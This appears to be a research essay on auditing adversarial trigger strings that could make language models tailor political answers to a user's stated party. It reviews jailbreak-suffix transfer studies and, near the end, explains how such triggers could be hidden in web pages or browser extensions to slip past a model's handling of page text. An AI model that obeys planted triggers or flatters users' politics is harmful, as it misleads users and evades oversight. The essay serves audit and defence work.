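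Political questions on the same topic also share vocabulary and arguments. A trigger that steers every answer about taxes towards welfare might widen the gap on many new tax questions without making the model more responsive to party in general. The next test therefore uses topics that were left out of the search. An auditor might search for a trigger using questions on taxes, immigration and healthcare, then test it on questions about guns and climate policy.

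Well-known questionnaires are too short for this check. Voting advice tools typically have 20 to 65 statements, according to *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), which instead uses thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. It includes every motion put to a vote in a given period, which also prevents researchers from choosing questions that suit their hypothesis. These motions would also show whether a trigger found with American cues works outside American politics, because the cues would have to name Dutch, Norwegian or Spanish parties. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a similar check, using a German questionnaire to see whether a political shift caused by fine-tuning extended beyond the US party system.

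To check that a trigger is universal, it is better to report its average amplification over all topics, with a margin of error for each topic, than to apply a stricter definition and judge it by its worst topic. The lowest of several noisy averages is biased downwards. Suppose that a trigger has a true amplification of 0.10 on every topic, with a standard deviation of 0.20 on single questions. If the auditor divides 100 questions into five topics, the lowest topic average will be about 0.05. With ten topics, it will be about zero. Marchenko and Somov saw this effect when they divided the examples in one dataset into ten random groups. The number of prompts with a significant gain fell from 17 to zero, although the model's answers were the same.

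### Other cues

The auditor next rewords the cue but keeps the user's party the same. If the search used "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the new cues could include "I am a Republican", a mention of volunteering for a Republican campaign, or a remark made in small talk before the question. A trigger that works only with the original sentence may be strengthening the effect of the request for a view rather than that of the party label.

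The auditor next tests the trigger with the opposite party's cue, then with a non-political one. The non-political cue needs to affect the model's answers even without the trigger. A user's love of gardening probably does not change a model's answer about income tax, so a trigger that doubled every gap would leave that one at about zero. Food preferences work better, because all six assistants in Timoneda's audit shifted towards the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The auditor can measure whether the trigger widens that gap too.

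The table shows four invented results. A positive number means that the trigger moved answers further towards the user's side.

| Republican cue | Democratic cue | Pizza preference | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.02 | The model follows the user's politics more closely |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 | The model follows only Republicans more closely, or had no room to move further left |
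| 0.30 | -0.28 | 0.00 | The trigger pushes answers to the right whenever the user names a party |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.28 | The model agrees more with any user |

An audit that used only Republican cues would show the same amplification in all four cases. In the third row, a party label shifts the output rightward whichever party it names. The fourth row is a general increase in sycophancy, which would still be worth reporting but would not be specifically political.

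### Longer answers

Searches usually score the probabilities of one or two words, but users read whole answers. A trigger might make a model more likely to begin with "agree" but leave the rest of the answer as balanced as before. The auditor should therefore have the model write several paragraphs on each held-out question and recalculate the amplification from those.

Longer answers need a judge, and a judge that is reliable on one task may be unreliable on another. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compared an automated judge of reasoning problems with other models and with native speakers of 11 languages. Agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.85 to 0.93 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.05 to 0.35 on whether a wrong answer showed a particular kind of failure. Placing an essay on a political scale also requires interpretation,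 so a judge's accuracy on simpler tasks is weak evidence that it can do this reliably.

It is also useful to run a test that doesn't need a judge. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* used questionnaires written and scored by people, presented the answer options in both orders, and read the model's answer from the probabilities of the first token. If amplification appears both on such a test and in longer answers, it is probably not caused by the judge or the answer format.

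### Other models

An auditor who makes claims about chatbots in general has to test the trigger on several models, each with its own baseline.

Meade and colleagues ran the most systematic test of whether triggers transfer between models. They used GCG to find 20-token triggers that stop refusals, and repeated each search three times. They applied the triggers to 13 open models and measured how much more often each model gave a harmful reply with a trigger than without one.

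The results depended on how developers had trained the models. Six of the 13 had undergone preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. Triggers from the source models that had given the best transfer in earlier work had an average effect close to zero on all six. Transfer failed even between the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 Chat. Searching directly on the larger version raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points. Models that had learned to refuse only by being fine-tuned to imitate example answers were much more vulnerable, and triggers from other models often worked on them.

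The training method may not be the whole explanation. The researchers trained two copies of a model with 1.3 billion weights on the same data, one with preference optimisation and one with fine-tuning, and found them about equally vulnerable. They suggest that the amount of data and model size may also matter.

The protection that preference optimisation gives may not extend to political triggers, because the models in this study had learned specifically to refuse harmful requests. Timoneda traces sycophancy to the same general kind of training, so a model that resists triggers for harmful replies could still be easy to push into agreeing with a partisan user.

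Meade and colleagues counted a trigger's effect as zero whenever it made harmful replies less frequent. This matters little when a model almost never gives a harmful reply without a trigger. In a political audit, however, amplification of bias can easily be negative, and replacing negative values with zero would make a useless trigger appear to work on average.

*Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* seems to suggest the opposite, since it reports that triggers found on a weaker model also work on a stronger one. The researchers had GPT-4o add text to 1,618 maths problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve. The additions led V3 to answer 574 of them (35%) incorrectly. DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, also answered 114 of those 574 altered problems (20%) incorrectly. Only 60% of the altered problems had kept their original meaning, according to a manual check.

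The researchers then chose three additions that could go with any problem: a piece of trivia, a savings tip and a question that hints at a particular number. They tested these on 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5% without an addition, and it got 4.5% of the problems wrong with at least one of the three. The 300% figure quoted in the first section compares these two rates. But three independent attempts with an error rate of 1.5% would include at least one error 4.4% of the time. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the rate with at least one of the three was 8.0%, and chance alone would give 8.2%.

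These chance figures are probably too high, because errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so some of the effect may be real. Individually, the hint doubled R1's error rate and the savings tip multiplied it by 1.7, but the trivia had no effect. These ratios are uncertain, because an error rate of 1.5% on 225 problems is only three or four wrong answers. The researchers later tested more models on 1,000 problems and found error rates up to 700% higher, according to a summary by Weights & Biases.

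Stronger evidence that irrelevant text can mislead reasoning models comes from *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which added a red herring to questions from a graduate economics exam and collected 45,402 answers from 38 models. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models with no reasoning mode.

None of this settles whether a political trigger would transfer to another model. A trigger can cause harmful replies or wrong answers in the same way for every user, but to amplify bias it must interact with information about the user. A political trigger might shift another model's answers to the right without changing that model's cue gap.

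The prompts that Marchenko and Somov tested are a closer parallel in one respect, because their effects also differed between groups. Four prompts significantly improved the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B on the group it had handled worst. None of the four gains held on GPT-4o mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts significantly reduced accuracy there. The prompts were readable instructions unrelated to politics, but the results suggest that an effect on one group may be particularly model-specific.

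### Control strings

Amplification compares a prompt that contains a trigger with the same prompt without it. This comparison alone doesn't show that the trigger's particular tokens matter, because almost any added text can shift a model's political answers.

D'Avenia and Basile (2025) used the Political Compass Test in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*. Before asking a model for its opinion on each of the test's 62 statements, they inserted the first paragraph of one of 18 Wikipedia articles, which covered six everyday objects, six genres of music and the six most recent US presidents. They combined ten phrasings of the question with four instructions to take a clear side, which gave 2,480 free-text answers for each article and model. A second model sorted the answers by how strongly they agreed with the statement, and the researchers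 used these results to calculate a test score for each of the 40 combinations of phrasing and instruction.

The table shows the average change on the economic axis, which runs from -10 (left) to +10 (right). The modified Llama was altered to refuse less often.

| Subject of the article | Modified Llama 3.1 8B | Original Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Table | +1.19 | +1.88 | -0.20 |
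| Cup | +1.02 | +1.33 | -0.31 |
| Chair | +0.55 | +1.17 | -0.31 |
| Jazz | +0.07 | +1.07 | -0.53 |
| Reggae | -0.16 | +0.29 | -1.27 |
| Donald Trump | +5.25 | +3.72 | +2.32 |
| Barack Obama | -1.58 | +0.26 | -0.20 |

Four of the six objects significantly moved the modified Llama to the right, and five did the same to the original. None had a significant effect on Mistral. A 1-point shift, or 0.1 on the scale from -1 to +1, is small compared with the effect of the article about Trump, but the Political Compass website put Trump and Hillary Clinton only about 1 point apart on this axis in 2016.

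D'Avenia and Basile did not combine the articles with information about the user's party, so their results show a stance shift, not amplification. But irrelevant text might well move answers given with a party cue and answers given without one by different amounts. Suppose a paragraph about tables moves the uncued answer 0.12 to the right but doesn't change the answer to a self-described Democrat. The answer to the Democrat is then 0.12 further left relative to the uncued one, and an auditor would count this as amplification.

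The trigger therefore has to beat other strings as well as an empty space. Let $r_1, \dots, r_M$ be control strings of the same length, in the same position. The controlled amplification is

$$A_{\text{control}}(t) = G(t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} G(r_m)$$

where $G$ is the average cue gap on the held-out questions. The simplest controls are random tokens, drawn from the same list of permitted tokens as the trigger. If the trigger produces a wider gap than all of 99 random strings, the probability that a string no better than random would do so is 1%.

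Random tokens are a fair comparison for a trigger that looks like nonsense, but a readable trigger may work simply because it is a sentence. The auditor should therefore also test more than one fluent, irrelevant sentence of about the same length. The modified Llama moved by 1.19 points after a paragraph about tables and by 0.07 after one about jazz, so the same trigger could look effective or ineffective depending on which control it is compared with.

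The last control pairs the trigger with a nonpolitical question, such as when to water tomatoes. The user's party should make no difference to the answer. If the trigger makes the model give Republicans different advice from everyone else, it has probably made the model more sensitive to any opening sentence. A further check uses simple factual statements, half of them true and half false. If the trigger makes the model's answers to these less accurate, it may be impairing the model in general.

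### False positives

A trigger can still widen the measured gap on new questions for reasons that have little to do with politics. Of these, incoherent text is the easiest to overlook when nobody reads the answers. Suppose the model leans right on a question, scoring 0.20 without a cue and 0.30 with a Republican one. If the trigger turns only the uncued answer into gibberish, which the judge scores as 0, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.30. The auditor should read a sample of answers from each of the four conditions and discard any trigger that garbles more than a few.

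Refusals can also make a trigger appear to amplify bias, even if the auditor excludes them from the average. If 50 questions have a gap of 0.10 and another 50 have a gap of 0.50, the average is 0.30. A trigger that makes the model refuse the first 50 raises the average to 0.50, even though the gaps on the remaining questions are unchanged. The auditor can prevent this by using only the questions the model answers in all four conditions, but the result then applies only to those questions.

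Switching to a version of the model that rarely refuses is an imperfect solution too, because the auditor is no longer testing the original. In D'Avenia and Basile's study, the original Llama took no clear position in about 35% of its answers, compared with about 5% for the modified version. But where the original did take a position, the modified version gave the same degree of agreement or disagreement only 68% of the time.

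A trigger may also contain a hidden cue that a list of banned words has missed. The numerical hint in the maths experiment, for example, suggests an answer to the model. In an experiment in *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a trigger placed before true claims reduced a fact-checking model's F1 score to 0.014. When the search also had to keep each claim's meaning similar, the drop was 0.642 smaller. Much of the original effect probably came from changing what the claims said, in which case the model's changed verdicts were partly justified.

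To look for a hidden political cue, the auditor can add the trigger to a prompt that has no other political cues and ask the model which party the questioner probably supports. If adding the trigger changes the model's guess, the trigger is a cue. The auditor can also shuffle the trigger's tokens. If the shuffled version works just as well, the effect comes from the individual words, which the auditor can then test one at a time.

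Finally, the trigger may mislead the judge. Hiding the prompt from the judge does not fully prevent this, because traces of the prompt can appear in the answer. Some answers collected by D'Avenia and Basile compared economic policy to a sink, and one imitated Trump's way of speaking. A judge could mistake such a style for a political position.

D'Avenia and Basile had a person label 200 answers, spread across all the articles, and the judge's labels matched 91% of them. But if a judge scored 9% of the cued answers with the trigger as +1 when they should have been -1, and made no errors in the other three conditions, those errors alone would create an amplification of 0.18. The auditor should therefore have people score equal numbers of answers from all four conditions, without telling them which condition each answer came from, and compare the judge's errors between conditions.

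## What amplification would show about political neutrality

Suppose an auditor finds a trigger that passes all of these checks. On ordinary prompts, the model gives Republicans and Democrats nearly the same answers, but six odd tokens make the answers diverge. It is tempting to conclude that the model was never really neutral. The argument runs as follows:

1. On ordinary prompts, the user's politics barely affect the model's answers.
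2. When the prompt contains the trigger, the user's politics affect the answers strongly.
3. The trigger is meaningless, so it added no political content and no instruction.
4. The model was therefore already disposed to follow the user's politics, and its training had only covered this up.

A disposition is a tendency that shows only under certain conditions. Glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. The trigger is still hypothetical, but existing research is relevant to the rest of the argument.

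### A case in which the argument works

The argument is strongest when a model's firm opinion hides the effect of the user's politics on its answer. Suppose a model strongly rejects a right-wing statement, with log-odds of -3 for "agree" over "disagree", and a cue that the user is Republican raises the log-odds by 1. The table compares two invented triggers.

| | Uncued log-odds | Cued log-odds | Gap in log-odds | Gap in stance score |
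| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trigger | -3.0 | -2.0 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| Trigger C | -0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.49 |
| Trigger D | -3.0 | -0.5 | 2.5 | 0.66 |

Trigger C makes the model less sure of its answer, whoever is asking. The cue still adds 1 to the log-odds, but that is now enough to change the answer, so the model already had the disposition before the trigger was added. Trigger D doesn't change the model's answer when there is no cue, but it makes the cue's effect 2.5 times as large. These figures cannot show whether the model already had this stronger response or the search for the trigger created it.

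An auditor should therefore report the gap in log-odds as well as in stance scores. But even trigger C supports only part of the conclusion. A firm left-wing answer hid the disposition, and few people would call that answer neutral. The figures also don't link it to a particular stage of training.

### How steady models are under ordinary wording

Many models do not meet the argument's starting condition. The Republican cue in Törnberg and Schimmel's study shifted the answers of all six leading models, so an auditor could reveal that response without a trigger. Models also change their political positions when the prompt contains no information about the user.

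In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this variation comes from the prompt's language. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell the model's "for" and "against" passages apart, then used it to place the neutral passages on a line between the two. The neutral passages' average place on that line is the model's "neutral point" for that language and topic.

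Language, topic and model together explained only 12% of the variance in the neutral point. The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of that explained part, or about 7% of the total, and the choice of model for 12% of it, or between 1% and 2% of the total. The remaining 88% of the total was variation between passages on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model. Each of those passages came from a differently worded prompt, and removing the randomness from the models' word choice left the split unchanged, so the researchers attribute this variation to the prompts' wording.

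Replacing one word or short phrase, such as "on the topic of", with a near-equivalent moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model.

These figures are limited by the classifier, whose scores for individual passages correlated at only 0.31 to 0.37 with human ratings, although its averages for whole topics correlated at 0.51 to 0.77. The scale also has no left or right, because each model defines both ends for itself. Most importantly, the prompts did not vary the user's politics, so the results show that a model's position is unstable but do not show that its cue gap is.

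The language of a prompt might itself act as a cue about the user. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tend to support the side whose language the prompt uses. Amayuelas and colleagues, however, found that their language pattern matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance.

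Alali and colleagues changed models' stances on some issues by varying the prompts, but no technique they tried changed the stances on the blockade of Qatar or the oppression of Palestinians. An auditor who tests only issues like these could wrongly conclude that a model with fixed opinions on a few issues has stable stances in general.

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, come closer to the cue gap. They define plasticity as a model's capacity to adapt its responses to context supplied by the user, and measure it as the difference between answers given with left-wing and right-wing context. Their 200 yes-or-no questions covered economic and personal freedom. Most models' answers changed little when the system prompt told them to take a left-wing or right-wing position, and listing nine detailed policy stances in that prompt also had little effect. But when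 the user's message included four example questions with consistently left-wing or right-wing answers, the models' answers shifted substantially, mainly on economic questions. The shift grew steadily as the number of examples increased from one to nine.

Much of that shift may not have been political. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the test questions, so that "yes" became the answer against freedom, most models shifted in the opposite direction from the one expected. The researchers suspect this happened because the models had seen similar questionnaires in training, but a change in how readily the models said "yes" could also explain it. Only Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano shifted in the expected direction on both versions.

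In a final experiment that mixed both versions of the questions, the two GPT-5 models adapted to the examples in all six languages, while Llama 3.3 70B hardly adapted in English. A trigger that widened the gap in Llama would at least meet the argument's starting condition. In GPT-5 mini, a few ordinary sentences already produce the effect that the trigger is supposed to reveal.

Adversarial instructions can also change the range of political opinions that open models will express. However, *How Far Will They Go?* (Ruiz, Serbina and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects differ sharply between models and transfer weakly from one to another.

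### Whether a strange string is meaningless

The argument holds only if the trigger contributes nothing of its own, and a string that looks like nonsense to a person can still carry meaning for a model. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) used a search to turn readable passages into strings that people cannot read, then asked models questions about the content. The passages described invented people and things, so the models could not answer from memory. With the unreadable versions, the models kept 82.0% of the accuracy they had with the originals, and 61.6% on a set of maths problems.

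A political trigger could therefore be a garbled instruction to tailor the answer to the reader's party. It might contain none of the words on the auditor's banned list. The auditor could check for such an instruction by having the model restate the trigger in plain English and testing the restatement as a prompt. If the restatement widens the gap as much as the trigger does, the model was probably following an instruction. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence against an instruction, since a model may use information that it cannot put into words.

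There are two main explanations for how a few tokens can dominate a much longer prompt. One is that the trigger moves the model's internal representation of the prompt into a region that normally corresponds to a certain kind of text. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* tested this on GPT-2 with the trigger for racist text that Wallace and colleagues had found. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer representations of each string and reduced the averages from 768 numbers to between 3 and 250 with a standard technique. The trigger was closer to racist texts, both those used in the search and others, than to sentences on other subjects.

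A trigger for anti-vaccination text also lay close to anti-vaccination sentences, but it was close to pro-vaccination sentences as well, and GPT-2 sometimes responded to it with pro-vaccination text. This fits what Heidenreich and Williams found when they tried to control both subject and side. The evidence is suggestive at best because, as the researchers acknowledge, reducing the number of dimensions in the representations can distort distances. The trigger also contained words about vaccines and doctors, so some closeness to text about vaccines was to be expected.

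The other account concerns attention, the operation by which a model draws information from earlier tokens into later ones. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) found in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* that suffixes that stop refusals on more requests also tend to have a stronger influence on the last tokens processed before the answer.

Something similar happens with text that nobody designed as an attack. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors broke words into unusual fragments, which often received disproportionate attention from the model. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that when irrelevant text was added to factual questions, attention in the model's later layers shifted toward that text and the correct answer's score fell. The damage levelled off once the irrelevant text reached about 50 tokens, and was similar whether the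 text came before or after the question.

Nobody has tested either account on political answers, and neither directly predicts amplification. A trigger that moves the representations of the cued and uncued prompts by the same amount usually produces a stance shift. The measured gap can still grow, as with trigger C, but the cue's own effect stays the same. A trigger that draws attention away from the rest of the prompt, including the cue, should narrow the gap. To strengthen the cue's own effect, a trigger would have to make the model rely more on the cue when it writes the answer. None of these studies has shown a string that does this.

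### What a search can reach

A critic of the fragility argument could accept that the trigger is meaningless and still reject the conclusion. The critic could argue that a thorough search can push almost any model into almost any state, including states that no user would ever cause. The trigger would then be evidence about the search, but little evidence of how the model behaves in use.

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) gives this reading some support. It uses ideas from control theory to study which outputs a short added prompt can make a model produce. For passages from Wikipedia, adding ten tokens or fewer could make the model produce the true next token over 97% of the time. For each of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, such a prompt existed at least 85% of the time. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer. If a search can do this,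 finding a string that leads to a partisan word is very weak evidence about the model.

But those strings had to work on only one passage, while a universal trigger has to work on questions that the search never used. Six tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152 can carry about 94 bits. Specifying a yes-or-no answer to 100 questions, once with the cue and once without, would take 200 bits if the answers followed no pattern, so the trigger is too short to contain them. If it makes the model give Republicans a Republican answer on every question, the knowledge of what Republicans think must come from the model.

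This finding is real, but it concerns what the model has learned rather than how it tends to behave. Any model that can write a convincing speech for either party has learned the same things. Most chat models will write partisan text on request, and few people would conclude from this that their neutrality is false. The trigger is more troubling only if it produces such text without a request, so it matters a great deal whether the trigger is a garbled instruction.

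Some evidence also suggests that models process such strings in an unusual way. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared how a small open model recalled facts when given prompts written by people and prompts found by automated search. The automated prompts were ungrammatical but could work better. The researchers found that the model processed the two kinds differently at every stage, and they suggest that it had accidentally developed a separate pathway for such ungrammatical text. If a political trigger used a separate pathway, it would reveal little about how the model treats ordinary users.

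Which side is right therefore depends partly on what happens inside the model. The fragility argument gains support if a trigger strengthens the same internal response that a party label normally causes, while the rival reading gains support if the trigger produces a similar answer through a different internal process.

### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

*The Amplifying Mirror* used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find the partisan direction mentioned in the first section. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 32 layers, each of which represents the text so far as 4,096 numbers. For each layer, the study trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the party of a tweet's author from those numbers.

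Probes on the earliest layers did little better than guessing. At layer 18, the probe had an AUC of 0.945, which means a randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time. The AUC was 0.935 in a stricter test on tweets left out of training. When asked directly to name the author's party, the model was right for only 64.4% of tweets. Many tweets have no political content, which lowers accuracy more than AUC, but the model probably also contains more information about party than its direct answers show.

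A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the study also changed the activity directly, in the experiment described earlier. Each push towards the Republican or the Democratic side was 15% to 30% of the activity's overall size. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be fairer and more effective after a push to the left, and that it would be a nightmare for taxpayers after a push to the right. Answers to some prompts without explicit politics also changed. Asked where to move, the model suggested Austin and Portland after a push to the left and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. Its advice about cars and home energy stayed much the same.

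Pushing along the direction does not reliably move the output to the intended political side, though. On repealing Obamacare, pushes to the left and to the right both produced arguments against repeal. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, a push to the left produced a warning against the idea, attributed to Barack Obama, and a push to the right produced an attack on Donald Trump.

Removing the direction, or ablation, also had uneven results. It turned a sentence about Bernie Sanders into a plain biographical note, but the model still described Medicare for All as a step back for patients and warned that repealing Obamacare would cause a health crisis. The study offers three explanations: the political lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may restore the signal.

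The most useful result for the fragility argument is that a chat model contains partisan structure that can change its output. But the probe learned from the way politicians write, and the study did not test whether a user's statement such as "I am a Republican" moves the model's activity along the same direction.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Testing whether training only hides a partisan disposition requires comparing the trained model with the model before that training. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its base version, which has had no instruction tuning. Tam gave both models 84 sentence openings on political and other subjects and, for each one, measured the activity at layer 18 along the partisan direction from the earlier study.

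The base model's scores ranged from -0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), while the tuned model's ranged from -0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). The text changed in a similar way. When given an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model continued in the foundation's voice, while the tuned model described it from the outside and listed its positions.

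Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Five features responded to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on the Biden administration. These features were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model, but on none of them in the tuned model.

Tam also artificially strengthened individual features as each model wrote. The base model called federal diversity programmes a joke when Tam turned up the anti-Biden feature, and a moral imperative when Tam turned up a progressive one. The tuned model gave a balanced description both times. Tam concludes that training left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the output. On this view, the model's neutrality is "functional", meaning it exists in the answers but not in the underlying structure.

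This is the most direct support for a covered disposition, but it has weaknesses. The probe came from the tuned model, so its scores have no established political meaning in the base model, as Tam acknowledges. The narrower range shows that the tuned model's activity varies less along this line, but not that the base model's activity was more partisan.

*The Amplifying Mirror* had found the same five features in the tuned model as it processed partisan tweets, so training had not disabled them. They were inactive on 84 short prompts that contained no information about the user, but a political cue might activate them, with or without a trigger.

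The two studies also conflict. In the earlier one, pushing the tuned model along the partisan direction reversed its conclusions, which could not have happened if training had cut the connection completely. The results may differ partly because a whole direction has more influence than a single feature. Prompt formatting may also have contributed. In the printed outputs, the earlier study's tuned model continued sentences in the style of web pages, including newspaper bylines and podcast descriptions, while the later study's model answered like a chatbot. If the earlier prompts lacked the usual chat formatting, instruction tuning may have affected the answers less. A trigger in a deployed chatbot would have to work with that formatting in place.

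Even the partisan score has to be interpreted carefully. The tuned model averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although its answers were balanced. About two-thirds of that figure is a constant that comes from the set of tweets. Most of the rest comes from a feature that responds to numbered lists and formal language, which happened to be more common in Republican tweets. A trigger could therefore raise the score just by making the model write more formally.

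A more basic objection to treating this structure as a hidden bias is that a model has to tell the two sides of the abortion debate apart to summarise both. One would therefore expect an internal distinction between Republican and Democratic text in a model that gives balanced answers as well as in one that takes sides.

The method could still help to settle what a trigger does. Let $h$ be the activity at layer 18 and $\hat{\omega}$ the partisan direction. The effect of a cue along that direction is

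$$\Delta(t) = \hat{\omega} \cdot \big[h(t,c,x) - h(t,x)\big]$$

where $t$, $c$ and $x$ are the trigger, cue and question as before. An auditor could compare this number with and without the trigger, then remove the direction and measure the cue gap again. If the trigger increased $\Delta$ and the extra gap disappeared after the removal, it would probably be strengthening the model's normal response to party. Nobody appears to have run this test. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since removing the direction does not remove all partisan content.

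### "Us" and "them"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, give reason to doubt the fragility argument's assumption that a disposition is fixed beneath the model's training. They studied a simpler bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "us" more positively than matching sentences about "them", in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Their 660 prompts covered 16 kinds of identity, including political ideology, but the results pool all 16.

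To find the internal connections responsible for the bias, the researchers estimated how much the bias would change if a connection carried the signal from an altered prompt, such as one with a placeholder instead of the identity. A small share of the connections, mostly in the middle and later layers, had most of the estimated influence.

In direct tests, replacing the signal in the top 1% of connections reduced the measured bias by 3% in GPT-2 Small and 36% in Llama 3, compared with 2% and 10% for the same number of random connections. The chosen connections matter more than others, but most of the bias remained. The replacements also worsened the models' performance on general language tests, so the researchers conclude that the bias relies on some of the same components as ordinary language processing.

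The connections also changed with further training. After further training on the works of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with the test prompts, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its 300 most important connections for positive text about "us", while Llama 2 kept 2%. Training designed to reduce the bias replaced all 300 in Llama 3. These results rely on an approximate ranking and two kinds of further training, so the exact percentages may not apply to other cases.

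The study did not use triggers or tell the models anything about a user. But if political responses are organised in the same way, a trigger would give evidence about only one version of a model. A routine update could change the connections the trigger relies on, and it might then fail even if the model still matched its answers to users' politics. The trigger's failure would not show that the developer had removed the bias.

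### Which neutrality a trigger would disprove

The conclusion also depends on what "neutral" means. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and declining to take one tends to favour the stronger side. Judging neutrality by its consequences requires predictions that nobody can make reliably, and judging it by intentions requires knowing what the decision-maker intended. Training data and human feedback also add biases.

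They propose eight approximations that developers can aim for instead. The last column of the table applies each definition to a trigger that widens the cue gap.

| Approximation | What it requires | Would a wider cue gap violate it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Only if it answers some users |
| Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering directly | Only if it answers some users directly |
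| Reasonable pluralism | The answer presents all reasonable views | Only if a view drops out |
| Output transparency | The model labels biased answers | Not if the labels are accurate |
| Uniform neutrality | Answers do not depend on the user's identity | Yes |
| Reflective neutrality | Answers match the user's own bias | Not unless they go further than the user does |
| System transparency | The developer discloses the system's biases | Only if the developer has not disclosed this one |
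| Neutrality through diversity | Users can choose among systems with different biases | No |

Uniform neutrality comes close to requiring a cue gap of zero, while reflective neutrality requires a gap. The adaptability that Bianchi and colleagues measured in GPT-5 mini therefore fails the first standard but meets the second. Fisher and colleagues recognise that reflecting users' views may reinforce their biases and reduce their exposure to other opinions. A critic could go further and call reflective neutrality sycophancy.

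The paper also raises objections to its own position. One is that a limited form of neutrality may be possible. The political theorists Merrill and Weinstock describe a neutrality of justification, under which political principles must not rest on the claim that one way of life is better than another. This is achievable if people accept that it depends on values such as tolerance. Other objections are that users may prefer models with opinions, that companies have free speech rights, and that presenting every view can overload readers or give weak claims too much credit.

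Measuring the cue gap requires no neutral point, so the impossibility argument does little to undermine it. The argument does challenge inferring neutrality from a small gap, because a model can be equally one-sided with everyone.

A model that passes one of these standards may still fail another. Fisher and colleagues found that GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek-R1 took a side without saying so in about 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and its labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases checked. Even if the 99.3% figure is right, an answer can mention both parties' arguments and still give the user's party the first and longest paragraph. A trigger could increase that imbalance without changing the answer's label.

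Whether a trigger disproves a developer's claim of neutrality depends on how broad the claim is. A single reliable trigger refutes the claim that a user's politics will not affect the answers whatever else the prompt contains. It does not refute the narrower claim that the model treats users alike on the questions they normally ask, because no user would type the trigger string.

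## Who could use such a trigger and how to defend against it

Ordinary users would not type a string of odd tokens, but other people can also put text in a prompt. An operator, a company that builds an application on someone else's model, writes the system prompt. Someone who writes a web page adds text to the prompt whenever a chatbot reads that page to answer a question. The danger depends on whether a trigger would let any of these people do more than they could with a plain instruction.

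### Users, operators and the authors of web pages

A user who wants partisan answers can just ask for them. In *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models*, the safety training of open models stopped only about 7% of 1,200 jailbreak prompts that demanded a slanted summary. Larger models were little better protected. On a neutrality scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3.1 70B scored 4.4 with a neutral prompt, 1.3 with a liberal one and 2.0 with a conservative one.

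A trigger would be more useful for deceiving a user. Someone could hide one in a prompt that supposedly improves a chatbot's answers, or in a browser extension that adds text to every message. The victim would understand a plain instruction to favour one party, but wouldn't know what six meaningless tokens were for.

Operators need a trigger even less. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the model should handle politics in the company's own products, but operators who build on the model may configure it to reflect their own values, within the usage policy. An operator could write "Give each user the answer their party would prefer" in the system prompt. Unlike a trigger, that sentence would probably still work after the next model update. A trigger's main advantage for an operator is deniability, because an inspector might mistake it for a formatting error.

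Someone who publishes a web page can't write a chatbot's system prompt, and developers try to train models to treat web pages as information rather than instructions. A trigger might get around that training because it contains no recognisable instruction. The page's author also wouldn't need to know anything about the user. If a self-described Republican asked a chatbot to compare two tax plans and the chatbot read a page containing the trigger, the trigger would strengthen the model's response to the user's stated party.

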